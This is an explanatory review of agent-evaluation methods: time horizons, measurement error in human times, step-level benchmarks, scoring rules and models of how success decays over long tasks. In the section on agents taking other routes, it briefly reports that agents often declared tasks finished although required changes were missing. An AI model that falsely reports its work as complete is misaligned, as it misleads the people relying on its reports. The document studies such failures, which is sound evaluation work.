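METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Under this assumption, going from 3 to 30 minutes adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both multiply the time by ten. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models.

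One analysis used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results, together with a spline, a flexible curve that relates difficulty to human time. The curve never goes down, so a longer task can't have a lower expected difficulty than a shorter one. Individual tasks can still be easier or harder than the curve predicts, and similar tasks can share part of that difference.

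The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where human working time is a poor predictor of how hard a task is for a model. A jump in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

To check that the spline was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on groups of tasks that they had left out of the fit. They compared these predictions with those from a version of METR's model that gives every AI model the same slope. The new method did better on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement came mostly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual models it was too small to be conclusive. The strongest models' results hardly changed.

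It isn't clear why the curve is flat there. The suite may happen to contain unusually hard short tasks or unusually easy medium ones. METR notes that its results depend heavily on which kinds of tasks are common at a given length.

The flat range matters for composed tasks because a 30-minute task usually involves more steps than a two-minute one. If agents had a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, as one reading of time horizons suggests, they should fail clearly more often on the 30-minute tasks. They did not, which suggests that extra length does not always reduce success. This evidence is indirect, since the short and long tasks differ in more than length and nobody counted their steps.

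Despite this finding, the chart is still useful as a record of progress. When Nguyen and Fithian put the models' estimated abilities on the same scale as METR's published horizons, the two almost coincided (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's numbers track general ability on these tasks very well, even where they are inaccurate as task lengths. But the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than those in the suite. Another flat range among week-long tasks would make progress look faster than it was, and a steep range would make it look slower.

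The logistic curve is also a convenient choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, a 2026 study of mathematical programming puzzles, fitted both a logistic curve and one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The study treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, not a fixed property of a model.

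### How errors in human times affect the results

Human times are uncertain even when METR measures them, because people differ in speed and few attempt each task. METR estimates that the time taken in 80% of individual attempts is within a factor of three of the task's true length.

The longest recorded times are probably too long, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest when random error has raised its time. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by roughly 25–40%, though METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain.

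Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after three hours, the task probably takes that person more than three hours, but METR's average excludes the attempt. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. METR says it excludes them because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

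ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in human times throughout the calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend is more stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If every recorded human time is twice the true one, every model's horizon is also twice as long as it should be. A rise from one to eight hours becomes a rise from two to sixteen, which is still three doublings in the same period.

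An error in the human times that grows with task length would distort the estimated doubling time. Suppose METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, so that a task recorded as eight hours would take a typical professional sixteen, while the times for one-hour tasks were accurate. If models' horizon rose from one hour to eight in a year, it would seem to have doubled three times, or once every four months. In typical professionals' time, it would have risen from one hour to sixteen, which is four doublings, or one every three months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR. The bias matters more as the suite relies more on longer tasks, few of which have measured times.

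### Length and difficulty in one number

A task can take a person a long time because it is hard or because there is a lot of it, and the working time alone doesn't show which. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the example of an elementary school maths test with 100 questions, which is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. The test takes 50 minutes but is not as hard as 50 minutes of debugging.

METR replies that its tasks have to be coherent units of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. It would therefore count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

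The reply works for simple repetition. Entering twelve separate invoices would count as a short task done twelve times, whereas counting steps or file links would rate it as harder. But a task can be impossible to split and still consist mostly of easy steps. An eight-hour job might be a long sequence of routine changes, each depending on the last, or a day of thought followed by a few lines of code. Both satisfy METR's rule and take a person the same time, but an agent might fail the first because it loses track of the changes and the second because it never finds the solution.

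Cotra argues that the problem grows with task length. Several people could hardly split the work of fixing one bug, but they could divide a month-long software project, and projects that take years of work almost always have separate parts. Because few tasks are inherently a year long, one of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. Extra people would shorten a bundle of separate jobs but not a single long line of thought.

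If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the parts. Cotra thinks this would work surprisingly often but probably not always, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole in ways that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task, so being able to do all the parts might not be enough to complete the project.

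Human time can also be misleading when people and models find different things hard. METR reports that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models had poor perception. People read a screen almost without effort, so perception adds very little to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian mention that human time was also a poor predictor of models' success on a set of video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically useful work.

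Another approach is to rate what a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents ADeLe, a system that rates each question on 18 scales covering attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and other demands. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or higher and has a written rubric that a language model applies. One scale, volume, measures the amount of work, so a long but easy task can score high on volume and low on reasoning.

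ADeLe then compares these ratings with a model's results. On each scale, the model's ability is roughly the level of demand at which its success rate falls to 50%. This works like a separate horizon for each kind of demand, measured in levels instead of minutes. The ratings also show how much of each demand a task makes, which the yes-or-no factors in *OmniaBench* leave out, and they can grade a new task before any model has tried it.

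For the invoice job, ADeLe might give a low rating for specialist knowledge and a moderate one for attention. Entering twelve invoices would raise the rating for volume, while a corrected invoice would mainly raise the ratings for attention and reasoning. The scales are harder to apply to agents than to questions, because the demands can depend on what the agent does. For example, an agent that opens the wrong invoice has to notice the mistake and recover, neither of which is in the original instruction.

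## Breaking workflows into atomic operations

Benchmark designers check each atomic operation separately and label it by type. This shows where in a task an agent goes wrong, which a difficulty grade doesn't. In the invoice job, finding the invoice might be labeled "search" and emailing the spreadsheet "send".

The checks show where an agent failed in a particular job. With the labels, an evaluator can also combine the results for each type of step across hundreds of tasks and report, for example, that an agent is good at searching but bad at sending. This is more useful to developers deciding what to fix. But the conclusion is sound only if a failure at a "search" step is really a failure to search, which depends on how the designers chose the labels.

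### Labels for actions on a page

*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024), an early attempt, divides what an agent does on a web page into 11 actions in three categories, adapted from research on people's digital skills. Operational actions include clicking and typing, navigational ones include using a menu, and informational ones include filtering a table and filling in a form. Most actions have finer types, so clicking a link is separate from clicking a button. Li and Waldo left out the "strategic skills" of the original research because they thought these could be broken down into the other actions. As a result, *WebSuite* has no label for an agent that performs every action well but in the wrong order.

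Li and Waldo tested two agents on single actions and on two complete shopping tasks, running each test eight times. During the shopping tasks, the website logged every click and entry. They compared these logs with "golden logs", which list the interactions a fully correct run would produce at each checkpoint.

| Agent and operation | Success when tested alone | Success within a shopping task |
|---|---|---|
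| SeeAct, clicking a link | 37.5% | 0% |
| natbot, filling in a basic form | 25% | 100% |
| natbot, filling in a complex form | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Both agents are long out of date, but the results show that single-action tests can overestimate or underestimate what an agent can do. The results also show that a label doesn't explain why an agent failed. Li and Waldo had to watch SeeAct's runs to learn that it was clicking the box around a link instead of the link itself.

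Labels can also overlap, since filling in a form involves typing. If an agent gives up on a form after one field, the comparison with the golden log shows several typing failures, even if the agent had no trouble typing. Li and Waldo therefore let a task's designer override the labels at a checkpoint, so that such a run counts as one failure to fill in a form.

### Seven abilities tested by changing the website

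*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) labels the ability an agent needs when something goes wrong. Its benchmark is now called BreakingWeb, and earlier versions were called WebStress and PrimBench. Agents attempt each of 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once after a deliberate change that a competent user could work around. For example, the site may report that it has saved a form when it hasn't. The instruction and the criterion for success stay the same, so the difference between the two results measures the effect of the change.

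Each change has a label for the main ability needed to recover from it. Yin and colleagues call these abilities cognitive primitives. The last column of the table averages their results for six agents that read web pages as text.

| Primitive | What the agent has to do | Example of a change | Average drop in completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Leave a blocked path and try another | A planted wrong answer | 33 points |
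| Verification | Check that an action worked | A false "Saved" message | 33 points |
| Grounding | Pick the right item among lookalikes | Near-identical products | 26 points |
| Planning | Order the subgoals and revise the plan | A missing prerequisite | 17 points |
| State tracking | Remember what is done and what is left | A shuffled list | 14 points |
| Patience | Wait or retry at a suitable rate | A slow response | About 10 points |
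| Exploration | Find another way to act | A hidden button | 7 points |

The small drop for exploration is misleading because agents already scored lowest on these tasks before the change, so their scores had less room to fall. After the change, they failed about a third of the exploration tasks they had solved on the normal website.

It is also doubtful that each drop measures a single ability. The project's earlier documentation, *PrimBench*, claimed that a failure after a targeted change could have only one cause. But the later paper says that recovery may require several abilities, and it uses the labels only to organise the results.

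For example, in one shopping task the agent has to buy the cheapest item in a category. The modified version adds three similar cables at the same price as the right one. The site also ignores the first two attempts to add anything to the cart but reports that they succeeded. An agent that picks the right cable but doesn't check the cart fails the task, and this is counted as a grounding failure.

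Yin and colleagues found that completion rates fell by 4.8 points on tasks with only lookalikes, 51.5 points on tasks with only ignored requests, and 57.1 points on tasks with both. They did not assign tasks to these groups at random, so other differences may have contributed. Still, many changes labelled "grounding" also interfere with the site's responses, and a good part of the 26-point drop may be due to poor verification rather than poor grounding.

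Using fewer labels would avoid some of these borderline cases. *StressWeb* (2026), a separate benchmark, divides each interaction into three stages: perceiving the page, choosing an action and having the site carry it out. But this would put planning and backtracking in the same stage. Yin and colleagues argue that with finer labels than theirs, many changes would need two equally important labels.

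### A graph of subtasks

Neither set of labels records which operations depend on which. *What Limits Virtual Agent Application?* (Bu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) records these dependencies in a graph. Its benchmark, OmniBench (unrelated to *OmniaBench*), has 255 subtasks in 49 applications, each with inputs and outputs such as a file. Two subtasks can be linked if the output of one matches the input of the other. Software combines the subtasks into about 36,000 larger tasks.

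The invoice job would be a chain of four subtasks. If the accountant also wanted a chart of last year's spending, making it would be a separate branch that joins the chain at the email step. The agent could do either branch first.

The graph also determines the score, which Bu and colleagues call the coverage rate. Each subtask has a weight proportional to its depth, meaning its level in the chain of dependencies:

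weight of a subtask = its depth / sum of all depths

In the invoice job, the depths are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the weights are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. An agent that only finds the invoice and reads the total has a coverage rate of 30%, whereas its ordinary partial score would be 50%.

Bu and colleagues also report scores for ten capabilities, based on the shape of the graph. The score for long-range planning, for instance, is the coverage rate on tasks with at least four links and at least five levels, so a misplaced click can lower it as much as a bad plan can.

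They conclude that agents are especially weak at identifying subtasks and following long instructions. GPT-4o scored 30.6% and 32.2% on these, compared with 69.1% and 66.1% for people. But people also scored lowest on these two. Across all ten capabilities, GPT-4o scored between 44% and 54% of the human result. It was about equally weak at everything relative to people, so the ten scores are little help in deciding what to fix first.

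### How ColorBench scores 15 capabilities

*ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a graph with labels for actions and tests phone agents on 175 tasks in 21 apps. The shortest solutions average just over 13 steps. In one task, the agent has to find a paper on a social media app, share it with a contact, download the PDF from another site and send that to the same contact.

The agents move through a graph of recorded screens rather than using a live phone. Each node is a screen state, and each link is an action that leads to another state. A run starts at the home screen. If the agent taps inside a marked area, the benchmark shows it the screen that followed this tap on a real phone. The agent can go back and try something else, with no risk of making a real payment. Every task has at least two correct routes and several typical wrong ones.

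To build the graph, Song and colleagues had two AI models explore four popular apps. One model listed the buttons and other elements on each screen, and the other tried them. This produced 6,300 screenshots. People carried out the longer tasks on real phones, which added 1,343 more. The researchers also recorded wrong steps that models had taken on the same tasks.

Next, a model merged screenshots that showed the same state. Similar screens sometimes have to stay separate. For example, a shop page can look almost the same before and after the user adds an item to the cart. After people checked the result and removed near-duplicates, 1,989 screenshots remained.

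Some nodes are milestones, which mark the end of a subtask. Song and colleagues sorted these into 15 atomic capabilities: search, find, filter, follow, like, share, send, copy, save, pay, set, location, navigation, memory and "others". The score for each capability is:

capability score = milestones of that type reached / operations of that type attempted

The denominator excludes operations that the agent never reached because it had already failed. Suppose 30 tasks require filtering, and an agent reaches the filter in 12 of them and uses it correctly in 3. Its filtering score is 3/12 = 25%, not 3/30 = 10%. The score is a success rate conditional on reaching the operation, pooled across tasks.

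Memory was the weakest capability. Ten of the 13 models scored 0%, and the best scored 50%. In the task with the paper, some models reached the download site without retaining the title, then repeated actions without making progress. No model scored above 36.4% on filtering. Four models scored 0% on saving, including GLM-4.5V, which was otherwise among the strongest. By contrast, every model scored at least 71% on liking a post.

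Some of the other scores are odd. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed only 6.9% of the tasks but scored 100% on navigation and 75% on saving, while Qwen3-VL-235B completed 30.9% but scored 0% on navigation and 29% on saving.

Small sample sizes are probably part of the explanation. Every model scored 0%, 33%, 50% or 100% on copying, which suggests that most models attempted it only a few times. Song and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't directly reflect ability and say that the low scores show why tasks fail. But a score of 0% is also weak evidence if it comes from one or two attempts.

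The failing step can also depend on the test environment. Song and colleagues ran some of the tasks on real phones, where the agent often failed too, but not always at the same step. One task was to have an app's question-and-answer feature write a reply and then save it as an image. The agent couldn't find the feature on the phone, while in the graph it failed to save the image. The failure would therefore count against "find" on the phone and "save" in the graph.

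### Steps that only some runs reach

More attempts would not fully solve the problem with *ColorBench*'s formula, because the runs that reach a step may still be unrepresentative.

Suppose an agent has to find 100 different invoices (step A) and read the total on each (step B). It finds 60 invoices and reads 54 of their totals correctly, so its conditional success rate at step B is 90%. When the evaluator tests step B alone by handing it each of the 100 invoices, the agent reads only 75 totals correctly.

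If the agent again read 54 of the original 60 invoices, it must have read 21 of the other 40, or 52.5%. The invoices that were hard to find were also hard to read, perhaps because they were poor scans that the search function could not index. The 90% rate is correct only for the easier invoices.

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 54 of the 60 runs that reached step B | 90% | How often does the agent pass step B when it gets there by itself? |
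| 75 of 100 separate tests | 75% | How often does it pass step B if someone else has done step A? |
| 54 of all 100 runs | 54% | How often does it get through both steps? |

Without the separate test, the evaluator would know very little about the other 40 invoices. The agent might have read none of them or all of them, so its success rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

This can make progress look like a decline. If developers improve the agent's search so that it finds all 100 invoices, but its reading stays the same, its conditional success rate at step B falls from 90% to 75%, even though it completes 75 jobs instead of 54. For the same reason, a weak agent that reaches a step only in the easiest tasks can outscore a strong agent that reaches it in nearly all tasks. This may have contributed to the odd results for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B.

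Testing the step alone removes this bias, but it also removes any problems the agent created earlier in the job. The 20-point drop for emailing in the first invoice example could therefore reflect both which runs reach the step and what state they are in at that point.

It helps if evaluators at least report unreached steps separately from failed ones, as *OSWorld 2.0* does by labelling challenges as handled, blocked or untested. BreakingWeb largely avoids the problem by comparing results on the normal and changed versions of every task. The average drop was 22.9 points. Yin and colleagues also report that agents failed 49% of the tasks they had solved on the normal website. That figure is harder to interpret because agents' results vary from run to run, so they would have failed some of those tasks on a second try even if the website hadn't changed.

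### Four ways to score the same work

Another option is to count unreached steps as failures. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) does this in KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents research a topic online and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has several checkpoints, each with several evaluation steps. If a later step can't run because something is missing, it counts as failed.

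They score the results by four rules, listed here from what they consider the strictest to the loosest:

- Success rate is the same as the completion rate.
- Average successful checkpoints is the share of checkpoints in which every step is correct.
- Average checkpoint fraction is the share of correct steps in each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints.
- Step fraction is the share of correct steps in the whole task.

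One of their tasks is a presentation for 12-year-olds on the history of video games. The task has 22 steps in four checkpoints. The table gives invented results for two agents.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Title slide | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Content slides | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Summary slide | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Images and credits | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average successful checkpoints | 50% | 50% |
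| Average checkpoint fraction | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Step fraction | 63.6% | 72.7% |

Agent 1 scores higher on average checkpoint fraction, which weights the four checkpoints equally. Agent 2 scores higher on step fraction because it did well on the checkpoint with the most steps. The order from strict to loose therefore doesn't always hold for these two rules. It also didn't hold for the best agent that Gill and colleagues tested. Comet, an AI browser running Claude Opus 4.7, scored 2.7%, 35.4%, 70.0% and 64.7% under the four rules.

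The looser scores can make bad work look respectable. Gill and colleagues considered one of Comet's slide decks unusable because its layout was so messy. It still had an average checkpoint fraction of 54% and a step fraction of 59%. Its average successful checkpoints score of 14% reflected the deck's quality much better.

Counting blocked steps as failures avoids the selection problem, but it can count one mistake many times. Comet failed 124 checks on the structure of its documents, and 84 of those failures came from a single task in which its deck lacked the requested slides. Most of the evidence that Comet is generally weak at structure therefore comes from one deck.

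### Whether people agree on the steps

All of these scores depend on how someone divided the task. The benchmarks report some checks on these divisions, but most of the checks cover narrower questions.

In KNOWS, an expert judged whether finished work met 100 of the evaluation steps and agreed with the automatic grader 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests the grader applies the steps fairly reliably, but the comparison didn't test whether another designer would have chosen the same steps. A second person reviewed each task, but a reviewer is more likely to agree with an existing list than to write the same one from scratch.

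In BreakingWeb, at least two people reviewed the label for each change, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers raised 48 flags, equal to 9.2% of the changes, but Yin and colleagues note that this figure doesn't measure how often people agreed on the labels.

Trained annotators accepted 91% of the tasks that Bu and colleagues generated by software, but only 41% of those generated without quality control. One control comes closer to testing the decomposition itself. GPT-4o reads only the written instruction and infers which subtasks depend on which. If its answer doesn't match the task's dependency graph, the software rewrites the instruction, but this only makes the instruction and the graph consistent.

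A better test would be to have several people independently split the same workflows into operations, then score the same runs under each version. If an agent's weakest operation changed between versions, the diagnosis would reflect how the designers split the workflows more than what the agent can do.

### When agents take another route

Agents often don't follow the steps that designers expect. In the invoice job, the agent might copy the October total from the supplier's yearly statement without opening the invoice. The spreadsheet and the email would both be correct, but a check that the agent opened the invoice would fail.

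How much this matters depends on the grader. With four equally weighted checks, the agent's partial score would be 75%. Bu and colleagues' method could give a much lower score, because it checks a subtask only after the agent has completed the subtasks that one depends on. If opening the invoice were the first subtask, the agent would get no credit for a finished job. The method does let agents do independent branches in any order, which is an improvement on comparing every action with a human demonstration.

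Bu and colleagues also measure whether agents, like people, tend to finish what they can in one application before switching to another. The score is the number of consecutive subtasks in the same application divided by the highest possible number. GPT-4o scored 49.0% and people scored 92.8%. An agent that stops early has fewer subtasks to count, so GPT-4o's low score may partly reflect unfinished work.

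BreakingWeb avoids the problem by checking only the data the website has stored at the end, so any route to the right result passes. KNOWS mostly checks the finished document, but 7% of its steps check whether the agent visited relevant websites, so an agent that already knew a fact could lose credit for not looking it up. ColorBench accepts several routes, but only those in its graph. A newer agent might try a good shortcut that nobody recorded, and the benchmark would have no screen to show the agent next.

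Agents also skip necessary steps. In 75% of the text-based agents' classified failures in BreakingWeb, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that verification, or checking results, was the weakest of four aspects of agents' work. It tested 21 models on 320 tasks, and another language model scored each turn for relevance to the goal, efficiency, use of information and verification.

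These process scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with task success, so how well an agent works only partly predicts whether it succeeds. Wu and colleagues also required a minimum process score for a pass, which they say filtered out 21.2% "lucky passes". Some of those runs may have been lucky, but in others the agent may have used a valid method that the scoring guide did not cover. Repeating the tasks would help tell them apart, because an agent with a valid method should keep succeeding.

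## What success rates on single steps imply for a long task

Once evaluators know how often an agent passes each operation, they can calculate how often it should finish the whole task. The calculation is short, but its assumptions may not hold for real agents.

### The product rule

For any series of steps, the chance of passing all of them is

P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps)

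An agent's completion rate is the product of its success rates on each step, given that all earlier steps succeeded. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for every agent. In the invoice job, the conditional success rates of 90%, 90%, 94% and 75% multiply to give the completion rate of 57%. But evaluators can't use this rule to predict the completion rate, because they have to watch the agent do the whole job to learn the conditional rates.

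The product rule replaces each conditional rate with the rate from a separate test. For the invoice agent, this raises the rate for emailing from 75% to 95%. If the other three operations had the same rates in separate tests as in the job, the product rule would predict 72% success, and the composition gap would be 15 points.

If every step has the same success rate p, the predicted success rate for a task of n steps is pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time. The formula assumes that a step is as easy in the middle of a task as it is alone, that p is the same for every task, and that one failed step fails the whole task.

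Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 95% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so the number of steps an agent can complete with 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles that number. An improvement from 98% to 99% looks tiny on a single-step test, but it raises the number of steps from 34 to 69. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scores on short tasks can level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

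The same sensitivity makes predictions unreliable when the success rate for a step comes from a small test. If an agent passes 95 of 100 trials of a step, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 89% to 98%. For a task with 20 such steps, the predicted success rate could be anywhere from 9% to 65%.

### When some tasks are harder than others

Suppose the agent passes 99% of steps in half of its tasks and 91% in the other half. Its average is still 95% per step, but over 20 steps it completes 82% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones, or 48% overall. The product rule applied to the average predicts 36%. At 100 steps, the agent completes 18% of tasks, compared with a predicted 0.6%, and almost all of the successes are on the easier tasks.

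The steps here are independent and the agent never corrects a mistake, so the prediction is too low only because the evaluator averaged the step rates before multiplying them. Multiplying within each task and then averaging gives the right answer. Wan and colleagues took this precaution with their chains of web requests by making a separate prediction for each model and simulated setting, so differences between models or settings don't explain why success was 33 points above the prediction.

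Differences between steps of the same task don't have this effect. If every task has ten steps with a 99% success rate and ten with a 91% success rate, the agent completes 35% of the tasks, slightly less than the 36% it would complete if all twenty steps had a 95% success rate.

Mixing easier and harder tasks also makes agents seem to improve as they go, even though their failure rate per step stays the same within each task. At the first step, 5% of runs fail. By step 21, most runs on the harder tasks have already failed, so 84% of the remaining runs are on easier tasks, and only 2.3% of all remaining runs fail at that step.

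### When agents can try again

If an agent notices every error and can retry the step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail. At 95% per attempt, that happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and the agent completes 20 steps 95% of the time instead of 36%. It makes only about one extra attempt per task.

The benefit depends on noticing the error. If d is the share of errors that the agent notices, the success rate per step is

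p + (1 − p) × d × p

When the agent notices only half of its errors, its success rate per step is 97.4%, and its success rate over 20 steps is 59%. Repeating the whole job once would also give 59%, but it could take twice as many steps, and someone would have to recognise which attempt was right.

The formula also assumes that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. A retry is often less likely to work, because a failure suggests that the step is hard for this agent. An agent that can't read a blurred invoice, for example, will probably fail again. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong accountant.

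Agents don't always notice an error immediately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this by treating a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails with probability b. If these are separate outcomes and the run has enough steps left, the agent recovers from an error with probability r / (r + b). With b at 5%, it recovers from half of its errors when r is 5%, and from 90% when r is 45%. In this model, an agent's success on long runs depends mainly on r, which depends on detecting errors.

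### When later steps become harder

The success rate on a whole task can also fall below the product of the single-step rates. Suppose an agent passes each of the first ten steps 95% of the time, but each of the next ten only 90% of the time because it has more material to keep track of. It would complete 21% of these twenty-step jobs. If each step were tested separately with a short prompt, the agent would pass all twenty at a rate of 95% each, and the predicted completion rate would be 36%.

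An earlier step can also pass its check and still make a later step fail. An agent may save the budget spreadsheet correctly but in an unusual folder, and then be unable to find the file to attach. An error that the agent has fixed can also cause later failures if the failed attempt stays in its context. Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate over a run even when the earlier answers were all correct, and less accurate still when those answers contained mistakes.

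But dependence between steps doesn't always lower success. An agent might misunderstand the software in 5% of runs and fail every step in them, but pass every step in the other 95%. It would have a 95% success rate at each step and also complete 95% of 20-step jobs, because its errors would all fall in the same runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that real outcomes look somewhat like this, with runs either going well or going badly wrong. It treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law.

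Steady decay is still common. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task. A constant proportional loss per step fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. A constant loss doesn't by itself confirm the product rule, because the loss per step may be larger than when steps are tested separately.

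### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids having to count steps by using human working time. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the human time and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. The success rate is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

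The model has only one number to fit, so one measured success rate gives testable predictions for all the others. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8³ = 51% chance of completing all three. The 99% horizon should be about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest data, the delay would be just under two years.

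Ord fitted the curve to METR's results for six agents and judged that it matched them about as well as METR's logistic curve, which has two numbers to fit. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found that across models, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A constant failure rate implies about a third, so agents were less reliable on shorter tasks than it predicts.

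People's results differed more clearly from what a constant failure rate would produce. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The graph also combined people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

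### Evidence for a falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets the length of task the agent can handle. If the shape κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and read these values below 1 as a sign that agents that get through the early part of a task become less likely to fail.

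In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this analysis and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. What convinced Ord was that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the two curves give:

| | Constant rate (κ = 1) | Falling rate (κ = 0.6) |
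|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for seven others, so the data don't show which curve is right. He estimated that telling them apart could require more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks. The two curves nearly coincide around the 50% horizon, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Any claim about when agents will be 99% reliable therefore depends heavily on which curve is used.

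A more basic objection is that each task in METR's suite has one length, so the curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow a single task over time. Ord had already noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper that mixing easy and hard tasks could make the failure rate appear to fall, as in the 99% and 91% example. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) simulated tasks that each had a constant failure rate, with some harder than others. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a κ of 0.53, which on Hamilton's reading would mean a strongly falling failure rate.

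Zhao also proves that a suitable mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can exactly reproduce METR's logistic curve if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. A ratio of a fifth meets this condition. The same curve could even come from tasks in which the failure rate rises as the agent works. Hamilton's and Ord's evidence therefore counts against all tasks sharing one constant failure rate, but not against each task having its own.

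### Separating differences between tasks from chance

Repeating each task shows whether failures come from hard tasks or from bad luck. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, organise the results into scenarios such as retail or banking, tasks within each scenario, and repeated runs of each task. Each task has its own success probability ρ for a given agent. If an evaluator runs M tasks N times each, the variance of the average pass rate is

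variance = τ² / M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / (N × M)

τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks, and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is the average variance due to chance within a task. More runs per task reduce only the part due to chance, so reducing the other part takes more tasks.

In a simulation of 20 tasks run 20 times each, the average pass rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks would give a standard error of only 2.5 points. An evaluator who did this might report a ten-point composition gap as a clear finding when it could easily be due to the choice of tasks.

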